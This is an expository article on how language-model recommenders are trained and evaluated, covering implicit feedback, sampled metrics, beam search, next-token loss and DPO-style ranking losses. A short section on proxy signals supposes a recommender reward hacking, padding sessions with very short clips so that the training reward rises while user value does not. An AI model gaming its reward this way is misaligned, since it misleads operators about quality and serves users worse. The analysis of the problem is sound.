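# Training recommenders to rank: next-token prediction, direct preference optimisation, and rewards that drift from what the platform values

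## How a recommender ranks items and what it learns from

A recommender system, or recommender, selects items such as videos, products, songs or restaurants from a catalogue and ranks them for one user. Its input is the user's history, usually what they watched, bought or clicked, oldest first. The user sees the top few entries in the ranked list. Conventional recommenders score each candidate item and sort by score. In recent years engineers have also used generative models, including language models, which write out the title or code of the item they recommend. Such a model usually starts with next-token training, learning to predict the item a user took next. A second round of training may follow, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. Either way, the training data come mostly from what users did, because platforms have little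 direct evidence of what users wanted.

### Retrieval, ranking and the single model

Much of a recommender's design depends on the size of its catalogue. Research datasets are small. The Amazon toys dataset used for tests in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) holds 11,251 items. Industrial catalogues can run to billions, according to *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023). No platform can run its most compute-intensive model over a billion items each time somebody opens the app, so most split the work into two stages. A fast retrieval stage cuts the catalogue down to a set of candidates, and a slower ranking stage puts those in order. Retrieval commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to users and items so that a user's numbers lie close to those of items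 the user may like. The system then looks up the items nearest to the user.

Large platforms often add a pre-ranking stage between retrieval and ranking. In any such cascade, a later stage can only order the items it receives, so if retrieval misses a video that the user would have loved, no ranker can recover it. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this limit as their reason for replacing the whole cascade at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, with one generative model that outputs a complete batch of videos, typically five to ten.

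Most of this research uses SASRec, a conventional sequence model, for comparison. Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced it in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. SASRec weighs the items in a user's history by their relevance to the next choice, then scores every item in the catalogue. Researchers also freeze a trained SASRec and use its scores as a reward when they train a language model.

### Implicit feedback

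Explicit feedback is what users say when asked, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the platform logs without asking, such as clicks, purchases and watch time. Implicit feedback is plentiful but lopsided. A click is some evidence that the user liked the look of an item. The lack of a click is much weaker evidence, because the platform may never have shown the user the item.

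*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) sets this out with three yes-or-no variables for each user and item: exposure (the user saw the item), relevance (the item suits the user) and the click itself. A click requires the other two, so

P(click) = P(exposure) × P(relevance).

The log contains only the clicks. Suppose a platform shows one film to half its users and it suits 5% of them, so 2.5% of all users click on it. The platform shows another film to 2% of its users and it suits 60% of them, so 1.2% of all users click on it. The first film looks about twice as good in the log, though it suits a far smaller share of the people who see it. A model that learns to reproduce the log will tend to rank the first film higher, so users will see it even more often and the next month's log will contain the same error.

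Librarians have this problem too. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that when an academic ebook has no recorded use, librarians cannot assume there is no demand for it, because readers may never have come across it.

The formula above lets us estimate each item's exposure and divide it out only if exposure and relevance are independent given the features the model can observe. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) says this assumption rarely holds in practice. A recommender shows people items it predicts they will like, so exposure and relevance are related from the start. This matters for training because preference methods need negatives, which are items treated as less preferred than the one the user chose. Some of these will be false negatives, items the user would have liked.

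### Measuring a ranked list

The usual offline test hides an item and checks where the model puts it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, follow a common version called leave-one-out: the last item in each user's sequence is the test target, the one before it serves for validation, and the model trains on the rest. Let r be the rank at which the model places the hidden item. With one hidden item per user, the two standard measures are

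- HR@K (hit rate) = 1 if r ≤ K, and 0 otherwise;
- NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) = 1/log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

HR@5 measures only whether a user's hidden item is in the top five, while NDCG@5 also depends on how high it ranks. If the item ranks third, HR@5 is 1 and NDCG@5 is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. For a second user whose item ranks first, both measures are 1. For a third whose item ranks eighth, both are 0. Averaged over the three users, HR@5 is 0.67 and NDCG@5 is 0.5.

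Scores on real data are low. On the toys data, Tan and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 0.0581 for SASRec, so the hidden item reached the top ten in about six of every hundred test cases. The other lists may still have been full of items the user would have enjoyed, but they omitted the one the user bought next. Both measures also have the exposure problem, because the hidden item comes from the same log. Neither compares lists across users, so a system can show nearly everybody the same items and still have a respectable average score.

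The number of items the model ranks in the test matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Ranking every item takes a lot of computation. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), a single test on one shopping dataset requires 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. Many researchers have therefore ranked the hidden item against a small random sample. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reports that the original evaluation of BERT4Rec, another sequence model, used 100 sampled items per hidden item.

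When the hidden item is ranked against only 19 random others from a catalogue of 10,000, guessing gives an HR@5 of 0.25, compared with 0.0005 on the full catalogue. Suppose a model ranks the hidden item 500th of 10,000, far below anything a user would scroll to. Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* gives the probability that each random item ranks above the hidden one as (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the hidden item's rank and n is the catalogue size. Here that is about 5%, and the number of random items ranked above the hidden one follows a binomial distribution, with an average of fewer than one out of 19. The hidden item therefore comes first in about 38% of draws and reaches the top five in 99.8%, although its HR@5 on the full catalogue is zero.

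Sampling can raise some models' scores more than others' and so reverse their order. In a toy case from Krichene and Rendle, recommender A puts the hidden item at rank 100 for all five users. Recommender C puts it at rank 2 for one user and between 212 and 5,342 for the others. On the full catalogue of 10,000 items, C has an HR@10 of 0.2 and A has 0. With 99 sampled items, A scores 1.0 and C 0.57. Averaging over more repetitions does not help, because the error is a bias. In their experiment on the MovieLens film ratings, the worst recommender scored best on the sampled measures. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) cites a later comparison of sequence models by Dallmann and colleagues, in which the order under two sampling schemes did not consistently match the order under full ranking.

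Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling in evaluation, but offer corrections for cases where it is unavoidable. The simplest correction scales the sampled rank up to estimate the true rank. With 19 random items and a catalogue of 10,000, an item ranked first in the sample has an estimated true rank of 1, while an item ranked second has an estimated rank of about 527. A 20-candidate test can therefore hardly distinguish between positions in the part of the list that users see. It may still be a fair test of a system that only has to order 20 given candidates. For other systems, a hit rate means little without knowing how many items the model had to rank.

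### Turning a language model into a recommender

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To make the model recommend items, an engineer puts the user's history in the prompt and trains the model to predict the next item. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The engineer must also choose which tokens represent each item.

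Tan and colleagues represent each item by its title, the simplest option, which lets the model use what it learned about toys or restaurants in its original training. Another option is a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens that identifies an item and is derived from its content. To build one, Rajput and colleagues use a text encoder to convert the item's title, price, brand and category into an embedding, which a second network compresses. The system finds the closest match among 256 stored vectors and uses its index as the first code. It then subtracts that vector, matches the remainder against a second set of 256 to get the second code, and repeats the step for the third. The resulting ID might be (7, 1, 4), where the first code captures a broad category and the later ones capture finer detail.

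Similar items should therefore share codes. For example, an item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than (10, 23, 32). Three levels of 256 codes allow 16.8 million combinations, and a fourth code distinguishes items that have the same first three. Because similar items share codes, what the model learns about one carries over to the others, including new items that nobody has clicked yet. However, *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites findings that compressing the original embedding into codes substantially changes an item's closest neighbours.

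The third option gives each item its own single token, called an atomic ID. What the model learns about one item doesn't carry over to others through shared tokens, but the model can generate an item's ID in one step. Li and colleagues ran their experiments with both semantic and atomic IDs, so readers can see when a result depends on the type of ID.

An unconstrained language model will sometimes produce a plausible title or code that belongs to no item in the catalogue. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before the system is used, an engineer builds a table that maps each possible beginning of a real identifier to the tokens that can follow it. At each step, the system looks up the tokens written so far and gives any token not listed as a continuation a huge negative score, such as −10⁹, so that its probability drops to practically zero.

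To generate a ranked list rather than a single item, most systems use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial identifiers. At each step it extends each of them by every legal token, multiplies the probabilities (in practice it adds their logarithms) and keeps the most probable results. Suppose the first token is 7 with probability 0.6 or 3 with probability 0.4. After 7, the legal tokens are 1 (0.55) and 4 (0.45); after 3, they are 2 (0.9) and 5 (0.1). A beam of width two keeps both first tokens and returns (3, 2) at 0.36, followed by (7, 1) at 0.33. A beam of width one discards 3 at the first step and returns only (7, 1), missing the more probable item.

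Li and colleagues use a beam width of 20. The remaining identifiers are all different, and sorting them by probability gives the recommendation list. An item gets no rank if its opening codes drop out of the beam, whereas SASRec scores every item in the catalogue.

### What the platform logs, what it rewards and what it values

On a video platform, the training signal can be far from what it is meant to measure. The log records events, such as a user playing six clips in an evening, for four minutes in total, and sharing one. From such events, engineers construct a proxy signal, the measurable quantity that training rewards. At Kuaishou, for example, Deng and colleagues pick out "high-quality sessions" for the model to learn from, using criteria that include at least five videos actually watched, a total watch time above some threshold, and actions such as liking, collecting or sharing. Platform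 value is what the operator wants recommendations to achieve, perhaps that the user is glad of the four minutes and still uses the app next year. The log doesn't record whether this happens, so people chose the five-video minimum and the watch-time threshold as reasonable guesses at which sessions went well.

The guess can fail in two ways. One is reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Suppose a model trained to produce high-quality sessions starts filling them with very short clips, because almost anyone who opens the app will then get through five. The reward rises, but nobody is better off. This happens because optimisation has led the model to outputs for which the reward no longer matches the quality it is meant to measure.

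Signal drift is a change over time in how well the proxy signal tracks platform value, and it can happen without any training. If the platform switches on autoplay, for example, videos play to the end with nobody watching, so the number of completed videos becomes a worse guide to what users value. In principle, drift can be distinguished from reward hacking by a controlled comparison. Drift is the cause if the signal becomes a worse guide while the model is frozen, and hacking is the cause if further training raises the reward but not quality while the signal and audience stay fixed. On a live platform, the two can reinforce each other, because a model that changes what people see also changes how they behave, and that behaviour supplies the next round of training data.

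When Tan and colleagues report reward hacking, they measure quality by NDCG@10 on hidden items and compare the reward with that. This is sensible offline, but a hidden item is itself a logged choice, so such an experiment can show that a reward diverges from accuracy without showing how either relates to platform value.

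## What next-token training optimises in a ranking task

Next-token training adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens of the item that the user took next. Let x be the prompt that holds the user's history, and let y₁ to y_T be the tokens of the item's title or code. The loss for one such example is

L = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The sum of the tokens' log probabilities is the logarithm of the product of their probabilities. That product is the probability of the whole item, so L = −log P(item | x). Training therefore maximises the probability of the item, even though the model predicts one token at a time. This assumes that items and valid identifiers match one to one, as *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) points out. If a toy appeared in the catalogue under two titles, the model would split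 its probability between them, and the loss would count only the title recorded in the training data.

### A probable item that decoding misses

Take a catalogue of four items, each with a two-token identifier, and a model that gives one user these probabilities (the losses use natural logarithms):

| Item | First token | Second token | Whole item | Loss if the user took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
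| a1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| a2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| b1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| b2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 3.22 |

Item b1 is the most probable and has the lowest loss. Greedy decoding, which is a beam of width one, starts with a and so never reaches b1. A wider beam finds b1 in a catalogue this small, but a real catalogue has hundreds of first codes or thousands of first words, too many for any practical beam to keep.

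The loss cannot reveal this problem, because two models can have the same loss on an example and recommend different items. Suppose a second model gives token b a probability of 0.51 and then gives token 1 a probability of 0.706. Item b1 again has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02, but greedy decoding now returns it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR*, illustrate the same failure with titles. "Bocchi the Rock!" has the highest probability of any item, 23%, but its first token has a probability of only 25%, against 45% for "A" and 30% for "The", so a beam of width two drops it at the first step. Among items that users took and that the model ranked in its top ten by overall probability, a beam of width ten lost 88.28% on their book data and 84.39% on their toy data.

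Beam search can lose far fewer items with semantic IDs and a wider beam. In *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (2026), a beam of width 50 kept 89.34% of the model's exact top ten on Amazon beauty products. The same beam dropped about half of all held-out items at the first token and another 37% at the second, so most of the dropped items were outside the model's top ten anyway. *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that 92% to 97% of the held-out items missing from the top ten had left a beam of width 20 within two tokens. That figure likewise combines search errors with prediction errors, and a wider beam fixes only the search errors.

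An engineer can separate the two by scoring every item exactly for a sample of users and comparing those scores with the beam's output. In the beauty test, every top-ten item the beam lost dropped out at the first token. Across the settings in *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, a beam that was wider at the first step and narrower later recovered between 0.96 and 10.90 percentage points more of the exact top ten with the same total number of expansions.

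### Does the loss ignore negatives?

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, argue that language-model recommenders trained with this loss do not consider negative items. They propose S-DPO, a form of DPO with several negatives per example, as the remedy. The loss does seem to contain only the item that the user took. But each probability in it is a softmax,

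P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = exp(f(y_t)) / Σ_z exp(f(z)),

where f is the model's raw score for a token and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The target's probability can rise only if its score rises relative to the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to any other token's score is that token's current probability, so training pushes down every alternative, and pushes hardest on those the model currently favours. If the user took b1 in the example above, the first step pushes a down with a gradient of 0.6. The denominator therefore supplies negatives at every step, although nobody chose them.

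This also makes the loss a ranking loss. Suppose the item that the user took has probability p. Probabilities sum to at most one, so no more than 1/p items can have a probability of p or higher, and the item's rank r is at most 1/p. With one hidden item, NDCG without a cut-off is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is never below 1/r. It follows that

−log NDCG ≤ log r ≤ −log p = L.

Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the ranking error. Item b1, with probability 0.36, cannot rank below second if the system sorts all items by probability. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved the result for a softmax over a list of documents and extended it to several relevant documents per query in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*.

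The guarantee is weak for improbable items, because a probability of 0.001 ensures only a place in the top thousand. It also holds only for yes-or-no relevance, not for graded labels such as star ratings. Bruch and colleagues compared cross-entropy with LambdaMART, a tree-based method designed around ranking metrics. On graded web-search data, LambdaMART's NDCG@5 was 5.3% higher, and the gap narrowed to 3.1% when they reduced the grades to yes or no. A later paper, *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025), describes softmax loss as DCG-consistent. This means that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss also gives the best ordering by DCG, the unnormalised form of NDCG.

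In *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the same small recommenders with cross-entropy over the whole catalogue and with binary cross-entropy, which uses the item taken and one sampled negative. On Amazon beauty products, SASRec scored an NDCG@10 of 0.0597 with full cross-entropy and 0.0353 with the binary loss, which suggests that a loss doesn't need an explicit negative to rank well. The best of four fine-tuned language-model recommenders scored 0.0492, with seven billion parameters to SASRec's 0.83 million.

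The evidence comparing losses is stronger than the evidence comparing small models with language models. Xu and colleagues averaged five runs for each small model but ran each language model only once. On MovieLens, the best language model narrowly beat SASRec, 0.1861 to 0.1812. Even so, much of the apparent advantage of language models in earlier work came from comparing them with small models trained with a worse loss, while the next-token loss already gave the language models a full softmax.

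### What the objection gets right

The softmax compares tokens, although the user chooses between items. When the user chooses b1, training on the first token lowers the probabilities of a1 and a2 together, because they share the token a, and leaves their order unchanged. It also raises the probability of every item that begins with b. If P(b) rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the second-token probabilities stay the same, the probability of b2 rises from 0.04 to 0.05, even though the user did not choose it. Training on the second token lowers the probability of b2, but the two effects may not cancel. If each item had a separate score, the same example would only lower the probability of b2.

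Sharing can be useful with semantic IDs, whose first codes group similar products, but with titles the groups are often accidental. For example, a first token of "The" groups a cookbook with a war novel. Most generative recommenders also give every token equal weight in the loss, according to *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026), even though some tokens distinguish among hundreds of items and others don't narrow the choice at all. Several newer methods give more weight to early or informative tokens.

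A second defect is that probability leaks to titles that do not exist. At each step only a few tokens can continue a real title, but the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *MSL*, split the loss at each step into two parts:

−log P(target) = −log P(any valid token) − log P(target | valid token).

Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.3 and all valid tokens together have 0.5. The loss of 1.20 then consists of 0.69 for leakage, the probability given to invalid tokens, and 0.51 for ranking the target among the valid ones. A model that stopped giving probability to invalid tokens would cut its loss from 1.20 to 0.51 without changing the order of any two real items. When Wang and colleagues measured the gradients on toy and book data, the leakage part dominated, and the ranking part fell much faster when they trained on it alone. Constrained decoding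 already uses a lookup table to rule out invalid tokens when the system recommends, so much of the training duplicates what decoding does. The leakage part also penalises invented titles that the user might like, such as a further sequel to a film they have just watched.

The loss also cannot use explicit dislikes. If a user gives a1 a thumbs-down and then takes b1, an engineer can mention the dislike in the prompt, but the loss has no term for lowering the probability of a particular item. Training on b1 pushes a1 down according to a1's current probability, just as it would if the user had never seen a1.

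The last problem is that the frequencies in the log depend on what the old system showed. Over a large log, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies. In the earlier example of two films, even a perfectly trained model would favour the widely shown film over the one that suits a larger share of its viewers. A larger model or a longer log would only bring the probabilities closer to the logged frequencies. The bound on NDCG does not prevent this, because it concerns the rank of the logged item.

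### Masking invalid tokens

The masked softmax loss of Wang and colleagues removes the leakage term and keeps the rest of the loss by summing the denominator only over tokens that can continue a real title. Those tokens come from the lookup table for constrained decoding, which took less than a second to build on each of their four datasets. On the toy data, the sum covers an average of 54 tokens instead of the full vocabulary of 128,000. The masked loss is never larger than the plain one and still bounds −log NDCG, so the bound is tighter. A model trained this way needs constrained decoding because its training does not discourage invented titles.

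The tighter bound alone did not consistently improve ranking. With only masking added, NDCG@10 fell from 0.0182 to 0.0171 on toys and from 0.0220 to 0.0135 on office products, although it rose on books and clothing. It fell because the gradient for a token is proportional to one minus the target's probability. When masking leaves few other tokens in the denominator, that probability is often close to one, and the model almost stops learning. This frequently happens on the first few tokens, which matter most.

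Wang and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature, which flattens the probabilities and restores the gradient. They set it automatically to keep the target's probability near 0.25. NDCG@10 then reached 0.0288 on toys and 0.0438 on office products. Tuning the temperature of the plain loss had no effect on toys and helped only a little on office products, so the gain depends on both changes. Xu and colleagues found a similar result with SASRec. When they tightened the bound by dropping low-scoring items from the denominator, the tightest version performed worst.

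The masked loss with temperature improved NDCG@10 by an average of 42.24% over the better of the plain loss and S-DPO, across four datasets and three ways of building the recommender. That is a large gain for a change of a few lines of code, but all four datasets consist of Amazon products identified by title. Recommenders that use semantic IDs have far smaller vocabularies, so there is probably less leakage to remove.

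### Correcting the scores at decoding

Even a well-trained model can rank badly if the decoder sorts by something other than the probability that training raised. Decoders for ordinary text commonly divide a sequence's log-probability by its length, or by a power of its length, because long sentences would otherwise score lower than short ones. *Decoding Matters* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this correction can distort the ranking of titles. If only one game in the catalogue begins with "Settlers", the rest of its title is almost certain once the model has written that word. The paper calls these near-certain tokens ghost tokens. They add to the title's length but barely change its probability, so dividing by length raises the title's score.

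Suppose one title has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Its probability is 0.25 and its log-probability is −1.39, which divided by two gives a normalised score of −0.69. Another title has tokens at 0.4 and 0.5, followed by four ghost tokens with probabilities close to 1. Its probability is only 0.20, but its log-probability of −1.61 divided by six gives −0.27, so it ranks higher. Bao and colleagues call this amplification bias. In their dataset of toys, titles average 15.8 tokens, but only 4.5 without the ghost tokens, and these shorter lengths vary little. They therefore remove the normalisation. The decoder then sorts by log P(item), the quantity that next-token training raises.

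The other half of the method, D3 (debiasing-diversifying decoding), aims to reduce near-duplicates in the recommended list, such as two versions of the same games console. At each step it uses a recommender that takes no text, here SASRec. For each possible next token, it adds up SASRec's probabilities for all the items that token could lead to. It turns these totals into token probabilities, then takes a weighted average of their logarithms and the language model's log-probabilities.

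In the four-item example, suppose SASRec gives a1 and a2 0.1 each, b1 0.6 and b2 0.2. Its total is 0.8 for b and 0.2 for a. With equal weights, the combined score before taking the logarithm is √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57 for b and √(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.35 for a. Greedy decoding now starts with b and reaches b1. SASRec corrects the first step because it scores whole items, while the language model could not account for later tokens at that step.

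Whether removing length normalisation or adding the SASRec assistant helps more depends on the data. On video games, HR@10 was 0.0610 with the original decoding, 0.0732 without length normalisation, 0.0659 with only the assistant and 0.0767 with both changes. On books, removing normalisation had almost no effect (0.0308 to 0.0309), and the assistant accounted for nearly all of the rise to 0.0354. Removing normalisation takes no extra computation and is worth trying on any title-based system. The assistant's gain comes from combining two recommenders, so it is weak evidence of how well the language model itself has learned to rank.

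*Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang, 2026) proposes a related repair for semantic IDs. In controlled cases, alternative descriptions of an item still retrieved the right item first 99.57% of the time, but they changed 38.4% of the exact IDs. The finer codes are therefore partly arbitrary, yet each one eliminates items during decoding. In TIGER, the semantic-ID model of Rajput and colleagues, only 29.9% of the held-out items that were plausible recommendations before this filtering remained after the last code. Wang's decoder uses a separate ranking of items for each user to support those items' prefixes before the beam drops them.

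### Training for the beam, or scoring whole items

Other work from 2026 changes the training so that beam search keeps good items. Doing this exactly requires simulating beam search for every training example, which took 4.45 times as long as ordinary training when Yang and colleagues tried it with a beam width of ten. BEAR takes less computation because it only trains each token of the target to be among the B most likely next tokens, where B is the beam width. Beam search always drops an item that fails this condition, and Yang and colleagues found that such failures accounted for over 70% of the wrongly dropped items in their tests. They report an average improvement of 12.50% over existing methods. *APAO* (2026) instead trains the model to score each prefix of the target above sampled rival prefixes, which raises a lower bound on the chance that beam search keeps the target.

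Extra training on the first token alone does little to help targets survive to the end. In *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation*, it raised first-step survival on the beauty data from 43.57% to 46.39%, but the share of targets that survived to the end rose only from 10.07% to 10.10%. Training on the first two tokens together gave lower survival at the first step than training on the first alone, but higher survival afterwards.

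Some systems avoid sequential search by predicting all the codes of an ID at once, but this causes a different error. In the four-item example, the second code is 1 with a total probability of 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a1 a score of 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.40 and b1 a score of 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.26, so b1, the best item, ranks below a1. *From Token Generation to Item Ranking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no decoder using only these separate probabilities can always recover the right order once the catalogue passes a certain size. For three levels of 256 codes, the paper's formula gives a limit of 766 items. Token-by-token models represent the full ranking, but recovering it with certainty requires scoring every identifier.

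Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system might as well score items directly. Their model, DiGR, averages the embeddings of an item's codes, compares the average with the language model's summary of the user's history, and applies one softmax over the whole catalogue. Training and recommendation then use the same scores, without beam search. Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy than existing generative recommenders on several datasets.

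With averaging, however, each code contributes the same amount to the score whatever precedes it, so for a given user the score gap between b1 and b2 must equal the gap between a1 and a2. DiGR therefore could not represent the four-item example, in which a1 and a2 tie while b1 is nine times as probable as b2. A richer way of combining the codes would remove that limit, but the loss would still be −log P(item), which takes one logged choice per example and cannot use a recorded dislike.

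## How direct preference optimisation becomes a ranking loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use a recorded dislike, because every training example contains a preferred item and a rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed the method for chat models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, using pairs of answers that people had compared. In a recommender, the preferred output is usually the item the user took, and the rejected output is a negative. Training starts from a model already trained on next-token prediction, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model.

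Take three items from a larger catalogue and a user who took A. The reference model and the trained model give the items these probabilities:

| Item | Reference model | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (taken) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation begins with an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores outputs and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. Let r(i) be the reward for recommending item i to this user, q(i) the reference model's probability for the item, and p(i) the probability under the model in training. The older method maximises

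Σ p(i) r(i) − β Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q and is zero only if the two are identical. Beta (β) controls how large the penalty is for moving away from q. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the item with the highest reward, even if the reward model had scored that item wrongly.

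This problem has an exact solution. Define

p*(i) = q(i) exp(r(i)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(j) exp(r(j)/β).

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. Training cannot change Z, so the objective is highest when p equals p*. If A has a reward of 1, every other item has a reward of 0, and β is 1, the best model gives A a probability of 0.232 and B a probability of 0.341. Halving β changes these to 0.451 and 0.244, which makes A more likely than B.

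Rafailov and colleagues then solve the equation for the reward:

r(i) = β log(p*(i)/q(i)) + β log Z.

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive when the model gives an item a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. For a given user, the second term is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect comparisons between items.

To connect rewards with choices, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Z cancels in the subtraction. Replacing p* with the trainable p and taking the negative logarithm gives

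L_DPO = −log σ(β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B))).

An engineer can minimise this loss directly on logged pairs, with no reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. Before the first step, p equals q, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. In the example, with beta at 1, training takes A's implicit reward to 0.693 and B's to −0.134, which raises the model's probability that the user prefers A to 0.696 and lowers the loss to 0.363.

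### A lower loss with B still in first place

The loss has fallen by almost half, but the recommender still puts B first because it sorts items by probability, and B's 0.35 is higher than A's 0.20. The implicit rewards give the order A, B, C, while the user sees B, A, C. DPO's loss depends only on how far each probability has moved from the reference model, where B started with a large lead.

A starts with a quarter of B's probability, so the ratio of A's probability to B's must rise fourfold for the two to be equal. The difference in implicit reward is then log 4, or 1.386, and the loss is 0.223. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule that, if c is log(q(B)/q(A)), the model ranks A at least as high as B only when the loss on that pair is no more than −log σ(βc). If the reference model had made B a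 hundred times as probable as A, the loss would have to fall to about 0.01.

The gradient makes such reversals harder. For each pair, DPO raises log p(A) and lowers log p(B) with a weight of β σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is 0.5 at the start of the example, 0.30 after the training in the table and 0.2 when p(A) equals p(B). It shrinks as r̂(A) rises relative to r̂(B), regardless of which item the recommender ranks first.

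Chen, Malladi and colleagues looked for this effect in chat models. They distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit rewards put in the right order, from ranking accuracy, the share that the model's own probabilities put in the right order. They trained three language models with DPO on human comparisons of chat answers. In the run they report in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched when the validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the progress came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order. Several published chat models had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets.

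Those percentages may not carry over to recommenders. Chat answers are long and vary in length, which affects their probabilities, whereas an item's identifier has only a few tokens and the reference model has already trained on the same catalogue. The rule about the loss carries over because it is algebra and holds for any kind of output. It also matters more for recommenders, because their users see the ranking itself rather than a single answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues say they do not advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of a chat model's quality.

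B may belong in first place. The user took A once and may never have seen B, and the reference model's 0.40 reflects what many users with similar histories did. The KL penalty exists to preserve that knowledge. But a falling DPO loss, or a rising implicit reward for the items users took, doesn't show whether the ranking has improved, so an engineer also has to measure the rank of held-out items. Sorting by implicit reward would not solve the problem, since an item whose probability had risen from 0.0001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 10 and appear above A.

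### Bayesian personalised ranking and the uniform reference

Recommender researchers had a loss of almost the same form long before DPO. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, observed that the usual models for implicit feedback predicted items but did not optimise the ranking directly. Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), works with any model that gives each item a score f(i) for a user. It compares an item the user took with one the user did not take:

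L_BPR = −log σ(f(A) − f(B)).

The recommender sorts by f, so a loss below 0.693 on a pair means that A ranks above B.

DPO replaces f with the implicit reward. If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the two reference terms cancel, and DPO becomes BPR with f(i) = β log p(i). This holds for every pair only if the reference model is uniform, giving every item the same probability. With a uniform reference and β = 1, changing the probabilities of A and B from 0.10 and 0.40 to 0.20 and 0.35 would reduce the loss from 1.609 to 1.012. Both losses are above 0.693 because B is still ahead, and the gradient's weight after the change would be 0.64 instead of 0.30.

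Chen, Tan and colleagues, who proposed S-DPO, use this connection to argue that DPO-style losses suit recommendation, since BPR has worked well there. However, their procedure starts with next-token training, so the reference model has already learned a great deal about the catalogue and is far from uniform. BPR's success is therefore only indirect evidence for DPO as people use it.

One could drop the reference model, which turns the loss into BPR applied to log-probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues varied the weight of the reference term on chat data, multiplying it by factors between 0 and 2. Models that had moved far from the reference ranked more accurately, but a GPT-4-based judge preferred their answers less often. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages what the model learned in its original training. A recommender with constrained decoding cannot produce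 broken text, but it can still lose what it learned from next-token training about items outside the training pairs.

### Plackett–Luce and the S-DPO loss

A user who takes one toy has passed over thousands, and plain DPO compares the toy with only one of them at a time. Chen, Tan and colleagues extend it with the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each place it picks one of the remaining items with probability proportional to w = exp(r). The ranking A, B, C then has probability

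w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_B + w_C).

The log does not show whether the user prefers B to C, so Chen, Tan and colleagues add up the probabilities of every ranking that starts with A. The factors for the later places sum to one, which leaves w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C). Substituting the implicit reward makes each weight w_i = (p(i)/q(i))^β, because Z cancels again. The loss is

L_S-DPO = −log [w_A / (w_A + sum of w over the negatives)].

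With one negative, this loss is ordinary DPO. In the example, all three weights begin at 1, so the loss is −log(1/3) = 1.099. After training, the weights are the ratios in the table, so A's share is 2/3.275 = 0.611 and the loss falls to 0.493, but B still ranks first.

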